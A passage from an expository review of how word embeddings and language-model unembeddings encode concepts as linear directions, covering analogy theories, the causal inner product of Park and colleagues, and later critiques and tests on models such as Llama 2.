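Several measurements fit the model. Across 1,000 random topics, Z mostly stayed within 10% of its average. The squared length of a word's vector should grow with the logarithm of its frequency, and the correlation between them was 0.75. For each relation in the Google analogy test, Arora and colleagues found the direction that best summarized all the offsets. The average cosine between an offset and this direction was 0.51, compared with 0.035 for the next-best direction. However, they measured each direction on the same pairs they had used to find it. They also didn't compare the true pairs with shuffled ones, which Fournier and colleagues later did.

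In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that word vectors spread evenly in all directions. If they did, the PMI table would have d equal eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues for Wikipedia text vary widely. Arora and colleagues' figures also suggest uneven spread. The smallest singular value of their word vectors, which measures spread in the narrowest direction, was 11, while the root mean square of all the singular values was 34.3. Eigenvalues correspond to the squares of these numbers, so the smallest eigenvalue was about a tenth of the average.

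This weakens the derivation of PMI more than the noise reduction, which only requires that no direction be extremely narrow. But the model doesn't explain the ratio condition. Arora and colleagues assume it for each relation they consider, and a space without preferred directions gives no reason to expect it.

### Distances between pairs of words

Ethayarajh and colleagues also derived a condition that uses only the counts of the words in the analogy. They add log P(x, y) to the PMI of a pair to get the co-occurrence shifted PMI, or csPMI. Suppose word2vec fits the PMI table exactly, its word vectors are proportional to its neighbor vectors, and every word has the same chance of appearing near another occurrence of itself. Then the squared distance between two words depends only on their csPMI, and words with a higher csPMI are closer together.

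Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equally long, so *king* and *queen* must have the same csPMI as *man* and *woman*, and *king* and *man* the same as *queen* and *woman*. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) pointed out that equal opposite sides don't guarantee a parallelogram in many dimensions, so the theorem also requires the four words to lie in one plane.

The theorem suggests that analogies should work better for relations whose word pairs have similar csPMI values. Across 14 relations in the Google set, the correlation between accuracy and the variance of csPMI was −0.70. For common countries and their capitals, the variance was 0.35 and accuracy was 95%. For countries and their currencies, the variance was 4.0 and accuracy was 9%. But the median country-capital pair occurred together 3,437 times on Wikipedia, compared with 19 times for the median country-currency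 pair. Rare pairs have noisier counts and less accurate vectors, so frequency could explain much of the correlation.

### Paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales proposed that analogies come from paraphrases, where one set of words paraphrases another if the same words tend to occur around both. For example, *king* might paraphrase {*man*, *royal*} because the words near *king* resemble those in passages that contain both *man* and *royal*. The analogy "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to *queen*" would require {*queen*, *man*} to paraphrase {*king*, *woman*}.

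They derived an equation for the error. For every word χ,

PMI(queen, χ) = PMI(king, χ) − PMI(man, χ) + PMI(woman, χ) + ρ + (σ₁ − σ₂) − (τ₁ − τ₂)

The paraphrase error, ρ, is log [p(χ | *queen*, *man*) / p(χ | *king*, *woman*)]. The other terms measure how strongly the two words in each set depend on each other. For {*king*, *woman*}, τ₁ is the PMI of the two words, and σ₁ is the same quantity computed only where χ is nearby. τ₂ and σ₂ are the corresponding terms for {*queen*, *man*}. The equation follows from the definitions, so it is true of any four words. It explains analogies only if ρ is small and the dependence terms nearly cancel.

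Allen and Hospedales also identified a problem for any theory in which a word's two vectors are identical. The PMI table would then be the product of a matrix and its transpose. Such a product can't have negative eigenvalues, but real PMI tables do.

In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) computed the error terms on 100 million characters of Wikipedia, using five-word windows and word pairs from BATS, the more balanced analogy set. Only 16% of the word sets that had to paraphrase each other, such as {*king*, *woman*}, ever occurred within one window, so the terms were undefined for the rest. Yet word2vec, trained on the same text with the same window size, did about as well as expected on analogies.

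For the sets that did occur, they compared the correct pair of words with about 100 million alternatives, made up of every pair from the 10,000 most frequent words. If small paraphrase errors explained why analogies work, the correct pair should rank near the top. Its average rank was worse than one million for 29 of the 30 relations tested.

A larger corpus would leave fewer terms undefined, and the ranks depend partly on how Fournier and Dunbar filled in the undefined ones. But word2vec trains only on pairs of a word and a neighbor, so its success can't depend on three-word statistics that are missing from its training text. The equation remains correct, but there is little reason to think that paraphrasing produces the offsets.

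### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues draw on psychology experiments in which people describe things by listing features. They treat each word as a list of d attributes, such as royal or not royal and male or female. Each attribute has the value +1 or −1, and in the basic model each of the 2^d combinations is a word.

The main assumption is that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. Let M(i, j) be the ratio P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)), so that log M is the PMI. Then M(i, j) is a product of d factors, one for each attribute. In the simplest version, where the attribute values +1 and −1 are equally common, an attribute with strength s contributes a factor of 1 + s if the two words share its value and 1 − s if they don't.

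The smallest case that contains an analogy has two attributes and four words. Let royalty have strength 0.6 and gender 0.2. Two words that are both royal or both common get a factor of 1.6, and otherwise 0.4. Words of the same gender get 1.2, and otherwise 0.8. Multiplying the factors gives M:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **king** | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| **queen** | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
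| **man** | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| **woman** | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

The ratio condition now holds exactly. In the *king* column, the entry for *king* is 1.5 times the one for *queen* (1.92 and 1.28), and the entry for *man* is 1.5 times the one for *woman* (0.48 and 0.32). Changing a word from female to male multiplies its entry by 1.5 whether or not the word is royal, because the royalty factor cancels in the ratio.

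Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For an attribute with values a and b in the two words, the logarithm of its factor is a constant plus γab, where γ = ½ log [(1 + s)/(1 − s)]. Here γ is 0.69 for royalty and 0.20 for gender. Each word therefore needs only one coordinate per attribute, √γ times the attribute's value:

- *king* = (0.83, −0.45)
- *queen* = (0.83, 0.45)
- *man* = (−0.83, −0.45)
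- *woman* = (−0.83, 0.45)

For example, the dot product of *king* and *woman* is −0.90. Adding the constant, −0.24, gives −1.14, which is the logarithm of 0.32. The offsets from *king* to *queen* and from *man* to *woman* are both (0, 0.90).

In general, log M has rank at most d + 1, so d + 1 coordinates per word, one for each attribute and one for the constant part, are enough to reproduce the whole table. Every coordinate is a constant plus a weighted sum of the word's attributes, so if four words form a parallelogram in their attributes, their vectors form one too, whatever the strengths of the attributes.

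Factorizing M itself, without the logarithm, spoils this. Here M(i, j) is (1 + 0.6aa′)(1 + 0.2bb′), where a and b are the royalty and gender of one word and a′ and b′ those of the other. Multiplying out produces a term 0.12(ab)(a′b′), which requires another coordinate, for royalty times gender. This coordinate is higher for *queen* than for *king* but lower for *woman* than for *man*. With all the coordinates, the cosine between the two gender offsets is only 0.25. (A model with fewer dimensions can avoid the problem if it leaves out these weaker combined patterns.)

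The model also explains why analogies improve as the number of dimensions grows. An embedding with only the constant coordinate and one attribute coordinate captures royalty, the stronger attribute, so *king* and *queen* have the same vector. Adding the next coordinate separates them.

### Removing the pairs themselves

Chiang and colleagues found in 2020 that even if the training data lack all co-occurrences of pairs like *king* and *queen* or *actor* and *actress*, the gender offsets in the resulting vectors still agree. Korchinski and colleagues discuss this surprising result, which would be hard to explain if a pair's offset came from how often its two words occur together.

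In the attribute model, gender affects how often a word occurs near every other word. If the model has N words, changing the co-occurrence table's entries for pairs that differ only in gender changes one of the N entries in each row. This moves the attributes' eigenvalues by at most about √N, while the eigenvalues themselves grow in proportion to N. With 4,096 words, N is 64 times as large as √N. Random errors in the table also contribute only on the order of √N. Arora and colleagues' averaging argument also suggests that the offsets would survive, because the pair's own co-occurrence affects only a couple of equations out of tens of thousands.

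The model also works when some combinations of attributes don't exist as words. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the words, which removed more than 97% of the table, and added noise. Analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions.

They then built vectors from Wikipedia co-occurrences for 10,000 words and tested them on the Google set. As they define accuracy, the correct word must be the nearest in the whole vocabulary, including the words in the question. Several results matched the model:

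- Vectors from log M did better than vectors from M.
- Accuracy with log M rose with the number of dimensions and then leveled off.
- Setting the co-occurrences of a relation's own pairs to zero barely lowered its accuracy, although it added noise that harmed analogies at high dimensions.

These tests don't directly measure whether attributes act independently, and in real text attributes often don't. Korchinski and colleagues mention words with several meanings, like *bank*, and attributes that form hierarchies. The model may still explain why some relations have a common direction and others don't. The singular and plural forms of thousands of nouns could differ in the same single attribute. *Clean* and *dirty* differ in one attribute and *up* and *down* in another, while synonyms would share nearly all their attributes, so neither opposites nor synonyms should have a common direction.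 This fits the near-zero agreement that Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar found for these relations.

### From neighboring words to the next token

A large language model's output layer also factorizes a table of logarithms. The table has a row for each text x that could precede a token and a column for each token z. The softmax makes the dot product ⟨W_z, h⟩ equal to log P(z | x) plus a number that is the same for every token, and training fits these dot products to the table. Levy and Goldberg noted an intermediate case, noise-contrastive estimation, which is an older method related to negative sampling. It factorizes the logarithm of P(w | c), the probability of a word given one context word, instead of PMI.

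The ratio argument also applies to this table. If the log-odds of *queen* over *king* equaled those of *woman* over *man* after every text, the differences W_queen − W_king and W_woman − W_man would be identical, except possibly for a component orthogonal to every hidden state. But that condition is implausible. "The ruler of the kingdom is a" may heavily favor *king*, while "The patient is a" favors neither *man* nor *woman*.

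*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified version of next-token prediction. In this version, each combination of values for a set of binary concepts gives a different next token. The preceding text determines the values of some concepts but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so the next token could be *king* or *queen*.

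Jiang and colleagues' first theorem considers only texts that leave a concept, such as gender, undetermined. If the log-odds between two tokens that differ only in gender are the same after all such texts, and the same for every such pair, then the differences between the paired tokens' unembeddings are parallel, apart from any part that has no effect on the log-odds after these texts. The condition holds if the concepts are independent of each other, much like the attributes in Korchinski and colleagues' model, but Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict for real language.

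Their other explanation comes from texts that do settle the concept. After "Her Majesty the", the probability of *king* should be almost zero. In the simplified model it is exactly zero, so the log-odds of *queen* over *king* should be infinite. No finite vectors can achieve this, so training keeps lengthening the difference W_queen − W_king, and its direction gradually aligns with W_woman − W_man.

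For example, suppose the hidden state is (1, 1) after texts that require a female word and (−1, 1) after texts that require a male one. Suppose also that W_queen − W_king starts at (0.1, 0.9) and W_woman − W_man at (0.3, −0.8), which point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.89. Each training step adds some of (1, 1) to each difference and subtracts some of (−1, 1), with more weight on whichever kind of text the model predicts worse. Both changes increase the first coordinate. One raises the second coordinate and the other lowers it, and the weighting moves it towards zero. When the first coordinate of both differences reaches 3, their cosine is 0.999.

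They approach the direction perpendicular to the widest-margin boundary between the two kinds of hidden state. This direction resembles the one Kennedy and colleagues fitted between two classes of words, but gradient descent finds it without anyone labeling the classes. It depends only on the hidden states, so it is the same for every pair of tokens. Jiang and colleagues proved this for fixed hidden states and a simplified loss function. When hidden states and unembeddings are trained together, the difference between the two hidden states also aligns with the differences between the unembeddings, provided the vectors start out orthogonal and equal in length.

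The proofs cover only part of the training problem, so Jiang and colleagues also trained small models on simulated data. They drew the dependencies between concepts at random, and the log-odds condition didn't generally hold. With three to seven concepts, the average cosine was 0.97 to 1.00 between unembedding differences for the same concept, and 0.97 to 0.99 between unembedding differences and hidden-state differences. The structure also appeared when they left out some contexts or combinations of concepts, and when they used Adam, another training algorithm. It was still reasonably linear with fewer dimensions than concepts.

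### The check on Llama 2

They then looked for the same alignment in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using the 27 concepts for which Park and colleagues had collected token pairs, most of them based on BATS. Unembedding differences for the same concept were noticeably aligned with each other, while those for different concepts were almost orthogonal.

To compare these token differences with hidden states, Jiang and colleagues took up to 150 book passages for each of four language pairs and averaged the difference between the hidden states of each passage's two versions. The average difference between French and Spanish passages aligned better with token differences for related language concepts than with those for other concepts. Sentence pairs from the Winograd Schema dataset, which differ in only a word or two, gave a similar result.

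The cosines were lower than in the simulations. The alignment between hidden states and unembeddings fits the theory, but the check doesn't show that gradient descent caused it. Matching log-odds, or regularities in how often words occur together, could also contribute.

### What carries over from word2vec

Karkada and colleagues give some evidence that pairwise statistics still matter in large language models. Their theory uses only co-occurrence to predict the shapes that groups of word vectors form, such as a circle for the months of the year. They found similar shapes in the hidden states of language models. They also cite several studies in which language models learned simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones, so later learning could build on a structure like word2vec's.

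Other parts of the explanation are harder to apply to language models. Word2vec's table is symmetric, because *king* occurs near *crown* exactly as often as *crown* occurs near *king*. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this symmetry to prove that constant offsets among word vectors imply constant offsets among neighbor vectors. The table for next-token prediction pairs tokens with whole texts, so it isn't symmetric, and constant offsets among a model's input embeddings don't guarantee constant offsets among its unembeddings. Most long texts also occur only once, so nobody can compute their PMI by counting. The model has to generalize from similar texts, and this depends on the layers that produce h.

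PMI also divides out how common a word is, whereas log P(z | x) includes it. Suppose gender had exactly the same effect on the PMI of *king* and *queen* as on that of *man* and *woman*, but *king* was four times as common as *queen* and *man* only twice as common as *woman*. The log-odds of *queen* over *king* would then be lower than those of *woman* over *man* by log 2, or 0.69, after every text, so the two unembedding differences couldn't be equal. However, moving from one hidden state to another would still change both log-odds by the same amount, because the gap of 0.69 stays fixed. For a language model, how log-odds change with h is therefore more informative than whether the unembedding differences are equal.

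## Concept directions in the output vocabulary of language models

The 2024 paper by Park and colleagues is about how log-odds change with h. It begins by pointing out that researchers who call a concept "linear" can mean three different things:

- The differences between paired tokens, such as W_queen − W_king and W_woman − W_man, all lie along one line. This is the idea behind word analogies.
- A linear probe can measure the concept. A probe is a list of weights, and its dot product with h gives, for example, the log-odds that the next word is French rather than English.
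- Adding a fixed vector to h changes the concept and nothing else, for example by turning an English continuation into a French one with the same meaning.

In general, no single vector does all three jobs. Park and colleagues worked out how the vectors that do them are related.

### Counterfactual pairs and separable concepts

In this framework, a concept is something about the output that can vary while the rest stays the same. The framework covers only concepts with two values, and the order of the values matters, so male⇒female points the opposite way from female⇒male. It also assumes that a concept's value can be read from the token; *king*, for example, is male.

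A counterfactual pair consists of two tokens that differ in only one concept, such as *king* and *queen*. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Gender and English⇒French are separable, because English has *king* and *queen* and French has *roi* and *reine*. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, because no word can be French and Russian at once.

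Each concept can then have two directions. The first, g, is a direction in the space of unembedding vectors. A vector g represents gender if, for every gender pair, the difference between the two tokens' unembeddings is a positive multiple of g. The differences can vary in length, but they must all point in exactly the same direction.

The other direction, s, belongs to the hidden states. Park and colleagues define it with pairs of texts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The two texts should give different odds for female against male, but the same odds for every separable concept, such as French against English. A vector s represents gender if the difference between the hidden states of every such pair is a positive multiple of s. (They call g the unembedding representation and s the embedding representation.)

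### Reading a concept and changing it

Their first theorem, on measurement, follows almost immediately from the formula for log-odds. Since W_queen − W_king = αg for some positive number α,

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = ⟨W_queen − W_king, h⟩ = α⟨g, h⟩

Only α depends on the pair, so g works as a probe for gender whichever pair fits the text. It also has an advantage over a probe trained on examples, because it depends only on the token pairs. A trained probe for French, for example, could also detect maleness if the French texts in its training examples were mostly about men.

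Taken literally, the definition is too strict for real vocabularies. It implies that whenever ⟨g, h⟩ is positive, every female token is more likely than its male counterpart, so no text could make both *queen* more likely than *king* and *actor* more likely than *actress*. Park and colleagues expect the differences to be only approximately parallel in practice.

The second theorem, on intervention, says that adding s to h raises the odds of *queen* over *king* but leaves the odds within every pair for a separable concept unchanged. The reason is that s comes from texts that differ in gender but not in, say, language. It must therefore have a positive dot product with the gender direction and a dot product of zero with the language direction. If we add c times s to h, the log-odds of *roi* over *king* become

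α⟨g_French, h + cs⟩ = α⟨g_French, h⟩ + αc⟨g_French, s⟩ = α⟨g_French, h⟩

A small example shows why g and s can differ, with *king* at (0, 0), *queen* at (1, 0), *roi* at (1, 1) and *reine* at (2, 1). The gender direction is g = (1, 0), and the French direction is (1, 1), at 45 degrees to g. Adding g to h raises the log-odds of both *queen* over *king* and *roi* over *king* by 1, so it makes the output more French as well as more female. The vector s = (1, −1) is orthogonal to the French direction. Adding s raises the log-odds of *queen* over *king* and *reine* over *roi* by 1 each, and leaves those of *roi* over *king* and *reine* over *queen* unchanged.

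The theorem covers only the odds within such pairs. If a vocabulary had many female English tokens without a French counterpart, adding s would lower the total probability of French tokens.

### Why training does not fix the angles

The angle of 45 degrees in this example has no effect on the model's output. Take any invertible matrix A, replace every unembedding W_z by AW_z, and replace every hidden state h by A⁻ᵀh, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. Every logit stays the same, because the two changes cancel:

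⟨AW_z, A⁻ᵀh⟩ = W_zᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀh = ⟨W_z, h⟩

For example, suppose A subtracts each token's second coordinate from its first. The four words then lie at the corners of a square. *King* and *queen* stay at (0, 0) and (1, 0), while *roi* moves to (0, 1) and *reine* to (1, 1). The matching change to a hidden state adds its first coordinate to its second, so h = (0.5, 1) becomes (0.5, 1.5). The logits are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 before and after the change. But the gender and French directions are now at right angles, and s has become (1, 0), the same vector as g.

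The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both versions. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary dot products and cosines between concept directions to mean anything. However, the size and direction of individual training updates do depend on ordinary dot products. The argument also applies only to the output layer. In a model that uses one matrix for both input embeddings and unembeddings, A would also change the vectors that enter the first layer.

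### The causal inner product

An inner product combines two vectors into a number and defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one example, and others have the form aᵀMb for a suitable symmetric matrix M. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if the directions of any two causally separable concepts are orthogonal under it.

Such an inner product connects the two kinds of direction. If gᵀMg′ = 0 for the direction g′ of every separable concept, then the vector Mg has an ordinary dot product of zero with each g′ and a positive one with g, as s must. If there are enough separable concepts that only one direction meets these conditions, Mg is s, up to its length. Token pairs are then enough to find a vector for changing the concept, with no need to collect matched texts.

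Finding M by brute force would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a randomly drawn token, the value of one concept is statistically independent of the value of any separable concept. For example, knowing that a token is French should barely help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. They draw tokens from the vocabulary list, where each counts once, rather than from ordinary text, where the two concepts might well be correlated.

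Suppose there are d mutually separable concepts, as many as the vectors have dimensions, and that their directions g₁, …, g_d span the space. Then every unembedding is a constant vector plus a₁g₁ + … + a_dg_d, where aᵢ measures how much of concept i the token has. By the assumption, these amounts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Let vᵢ be the variance of aᵢ, let V be the diagonal matrix of these variances, and let G be the matrix with the directions as its columns. The covariance matrix of the unembeddings, which Park and colleagues write as Cov(γ), is then

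Cov(γ) = GVGᵀ, and therefore GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = V⁻¹

The second equation says that gᵢᵀCov(γ)⁻¹gⱼ is zero for any two different concepts. So M = Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a causal inner product, which anyone with the unembedding matrix can compute:

⟨a, b⟩_C = aᵀCov(γ)⁻¹b

In the example with four words, the covariance matrix has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying the inverse by g = (1, 0) gives (4, −4), which has the same direction as s. The directions match exactly because each combination of gender and language occurs once. Without *reine*, gender and language would be correlated in the vocabulary, and the same calculation would give (6, −3). Adding that vector raises *queen* relative to *king* by 6, but it also raises *roi* relative to *king* by 3. Real vocabularies have similar gaps. For example, Llama 2 has no single token for *princess*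 and splits it into *prin* and *cess*.

Unlike the ordinary dot product, this inner product doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of A, because transforming the unembeddings also transforms their covariance matrix, and the two effects cancel. Another way to compute it is to whiten the unembeddings, multiplying each one by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) so that they spread equally in all directions, and then take ordinary dot products.

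Orthogonality does not fully determine the matrix. A symmetric d-by-d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and requiring all pairs of d concepts to be orthogonal fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them. The remaining d set a scale for each concept, which Park and colleagues collect in a diagonal matrix D. They have no principle for choosing D and use the identity matrix, which gives Cov(γ)⁻¹. The choice affects some angles. If the four words are at the corners of a square, the angle between the steps from *king* to *reine* and from *king* to *queen* is 45 degrees. Doubling the scale for gender reduces this to 27 degrees, while gender and French stay at right angles.

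### Experiments on Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, whose unembeddings have 4,096 dimensions. Besides relations from BATS, their 27 concepts included capitalization, common versus rare words, and four pairs of languages. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, which left 63 pairs for singular and plural, 11 for male and female, and only 4 for pronouns and their possessives. Some tokens have more than one use, which adds noise to their vectors. The token for the French word *est* (east), for example, is also the first piece of *estuary*.

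The first test was whether the pairs for a concept share a direction. Each pair's difference was projected, using the causal inner product, onto the average difference of the concept's other pairs. Including the pair itself in the average would have inflated its projection. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the projections were clearly larger than those of 100,000 random token pairs. The exception was thing⇒part, as in *bus* and *seats*, which belongs to the lexicographic group of BATS. The pairs in this group's relations had hardly any common direction in word2vec either.

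Country⇒capital passed the test, although encyclopedic relations in word2vec had done little better than shuffled pairs. The two results are compatible because this test used random token pairs, which are a weaker baseline than shuffled pairs. A direction from countries as a group to capitals as a group is enough to beat random pairs.

The next test was whether separable concepts are orthogonal. Most pairs of concepts had a causal inner product close to zero. The larger values were mainly among the ten verb concepts and among the four language pairs. Capitalization also had larger inner products with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while German capitalizes all nouns.

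Park and colleagues were surprised that the ordinary dot product also worked fairly well on Llama 2, though the causal inner product worked better. For example, English⇒French, French⇒German and French⇒Spanish all involve French, but the first had little overlap with the other two under the ordinary dot product and a large causal inner product with both. The direction for common against rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts under the ordinary dot product and much less under the causal one. In Google's Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product failed to reflect meaning, while the causal one still worked. They suggest that this may be because Gemma uses one matrix for its input embeddings and unembeddings.

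They also checked that the amounts of separable concepts are uncorrelated across Llama 2's tokens, as the theory assumes. This check repeats the orthogonality test and adds no independent evidence, because when M is Cov(γ)⁻¹, the covariance between the amounts of two concepts equals their causal inner product.

In a measurement test on about 215 passages each from French and Spanish Wikipedia, the inner product ⟨g, h⟩, with g as the French⇒Spanish direction, was mostly negative for French passages and positive for Spanish ones. The male⇒female direction didn't separate the two languages.

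The intervention test used 15 openings for which *king* was the most likely next token, and added α times Cov(γ)⁻¹g to h. With the male⇒female direction, the log-odds of *queen* over *king* rose steadily with α, while those of *King* over *king* hardly changed. With the lowercase⇒uppercase direction, the log-odds of *King* over *king* rose instead, and those of *queen* over *king* hardly changed. The French⇒Spanish direction had almost no effect on either.

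After "Long live the", the most likely next token was initially *king*. At α = 0.1 it was *Queen*, and from α = 0.2 it was *queen*. By α = 0.4, *king* had dropped out of the top five, which now included *lady*, *woman* and *women*. The vector therefore made a class of tokens more likely, including some that fit the sentence poorly.

At α = 0.2, *her* was the most likely token after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a". Park and colleagues list it among the words that reflect the concept, but it was already the fourth most likely token before the intervention, probably as the start of *hereditary*. If so, the female direction raised the probability of *hereditary* only because the word begins with a female pronoun.

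### Right angles by default

In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Golechha and Nandi (2024) criticized the orthogonality result. They reran the code from a follow-up paper in which Park and colleagues extended the theory to hierarchical concepts, such as mammals among animals, but replaced the animals with emotions. They found that words for joy were roughly orthogonal to the direction for sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They also found orthogonality when they used categories of random words, one of which contained *toaster*, *penguin* and *submarine*.

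The cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of only 1/√d, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2. Two unrelated concepts should therefore have a cosine near zero, and so should two sets of words that don't express a concept at all.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024) extended the criticism to the original paper and argued that whitening makes the problem worse. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its token vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented categories would pass the test. Their example divides the first six letters of the alphabet into "bleggs" and "rubes". Real models have more tokens than dimensions (d), so whitening can't make all the vectors orthogonal, but it still spreads them as evenly as possible. If the whitened vectors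 are about equally long, the typical cosine between two of them is close to 1/√d, whatever the original vectors were. Golechha and colleagues found the same geometry in a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

Because of this, the many near-zero entries in Park and colleagues' comparison of 27 concepts provide little evidence. Some of the larger entries are also less informative than they seem. If two concepts use the same starting words, as *accept*⇒*accepts* and *accept*⇒*accepted* do, both differences subtract the same vector, so their cosine would be about 0.5 even if the whitened vectors were random. Shared words don't explain the overlap between capitalization and languages as easily.

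The criticism doesn't affect the leave-one-out test, and it makes the result more impressive. If the vectors were random, the difference between the two vectors in a left-out pair would be nearly orthogonal to the average difference of the other pairs, just like the difference between two random tokens. But for 26 concepts, the left-out differences were clearly aligned with that average.

Golechha and Nandi also argued that a transformation that makes opposites orthogonal rules out steering in both directions, but this depends on how one represents the opposites. If joy and sadness are two categories, each has its own vector, and these vectors can be orthogonal. If sadness⇒joy is one concept with two values, as in the 2024 paper, it has a single vector, and subtracting that vector steers towards sadness.

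A better baseline is hard to find. The 2026 paper *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* reports that in Gemma 2B, the step from a category to a subcategory is nearly orthogonal to the category's vector, while the step and vector are far from orthogonal when the category is shuffled. However, Lee and colleagues point out that this kind of contrast is largely automatic. If the vectors for *mammal* and an unrelated category r are orthogonal, then ⟨mammal − r, r⟩ is −|r|², which can't be zero.

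Some evidence suggests that whitening helps in other ways. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks each vector down into a few directions from a large learned set. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to unembeddings and obtained meaningful directions only after whitening. This supports whitening as a preparation step, but it doesn't show that right angles between concepts reflect separability.

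### Tests on newer models and more languages

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) repeats most of these experiments on Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. It covers all 28 pairings of eight languages: English, German, Dutch, Swedish, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Most pairings had a consistent direction in the leave-one-out test, though the signal was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

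Most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening alone can produce this, so they looked at the exceptions, which tended to involve similar languages. For example, the Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated French passages from Spanish ones. These exceptions are better evidence than the near-zero values, because overlaps between random vectors would not be expected to follow language families. The overlaps may reflect shared spelling as much as shared meaning, since related languages have many pieces of words in common.

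Adding the vectors to h shifted the log-odds in the expected direction in all three models, but gave only limited control over the text the models then generated. The theorem covers the odds between two tokens at one position. In a longer passage, each new token changes the next hidden state, and many words consist of several tokens.

A different test of the causal inner product gave a negative result. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) reasoned that if this inner product captures meaning, whitening should make it easier to carry a concept vector from one language to another by rotation. They tested 17 models from several families, including Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2, on four language pairs. As a control, they whitened with a fake covariance matrix that had the same variances as the real one but in random directions. Real whitening beat plain rotation in 50.3% of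 comparisons, and fake whitening beat it in 51.0%.

The directions in the real covariance matrix therefore made no measurable difference. This is evidence against the hope that the causal inner product would help move vectors between languages, but it does not contradict the theorems, which do not cover such moves.

Another finding by Acharya and colleagues fits the theory better. In the four models they checked, concept directions built from unembedding differences lay more in the high-variance directions of the unembeddings than random token differences did. But in 13 of the 17 models, concept directions built from hidden states lay more in the low-variance directions than random vectors did. We would expect a contrast like this from the formula s = Cov(γ)⁻¹g, because multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks the high-variance parts of g and enlarges the low-variance parts. The agreement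 is only qualitative, since the hidden-state directions came from pairs of words, not from the carefully matched texts in the definition.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), three of whom worked on the original theory, propose a different geometry in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. They argue that distances between hidden states should reflect how much the resulting probabilities differ. For small changes in h, this distance also depends on a covariance matrix of the unembeddings, but each token is weighted by its current probability. After "Long live the", *king* and *queen* would count far more than *carburetor*, whereas Cov(γ) counts all tokens equally and is the same for every text. They also introduce a method called dual steering and prove that it changes a target concept while changing others as little as possible. In their experiments, it also made steering more stable and easier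 to control.

### One hypothesis or several

Counterfactual pairs limit which concepts the theory can handle. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that truthfulness has no token pair, and that one pair can stand for several concepts. *King* and *queen*, for example, are also playing cards and chess pieces. The theorems also apply only to h, the output of the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and that nobody has fully explained why. They therefore want researchers who claim linear structure to name the layer and to specify whether the model's vectors only contain the information or the model also uses it.

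Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that even this leaves something out. A claim about a representation should also specify which transformations count as leaving the representation the same. (Mathematicians call such a collection of transformations a group, and its effect on the vectors a group action.) The more transformations one allows, the fewer properties survive:

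| Allowed transformations | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Whether offsets are parallel; the dimensions of subspaces |
| Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, plus a shift | Also the angles between offsets |
| Rotations and reflections, plus a shift | Also lengths and distances |

On this view, the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and only some of them must still hold after an invertible linear map is applied to the vectors. If the offsets from male to female words are parallel, they stay parallel under any such map. But the map can change the angle between the gender and French directions, so a claim that they are at right angles may no longer hold unless the inner product changes along with the vectors.

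Yao and colleagues also distinguish between offsets and probes, although computers store both in the same format. If A transforms the vectors of a space, an offset v becomes Av, but a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw to keep giving the same readings. Researchers often compute the cosine between a probe and a steering vector as if they were the same kind of object. In the example with four words, the probe for gender is (1, 0) and the steering vector is (1, −1), so their cosine is 0.71. The cosine rises to 1 after the transformation that puts the words at the corners of a square, and other choices of A can bring it as close to zero as one likes. None of these transformations changes the model's output.

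The same mismatch can occur within a single study. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that one direction controls whether chat models refuse requests. They added a vector to the hidden states at its original length, and in another experiment removed the hidden states' component along that vector, which doesn't depend on the vector's length. Yao and colleagues accept that both interventions work, but argue that they support different claims.

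One reply is that training produces one particular set of numbers, so the angles in that model are facts about it, even if other versions are possible. Yao and colleagues agree, but say that anyone who draws a more general conclusion must show that the angles stay the same across training runs, which researchers rarely do.

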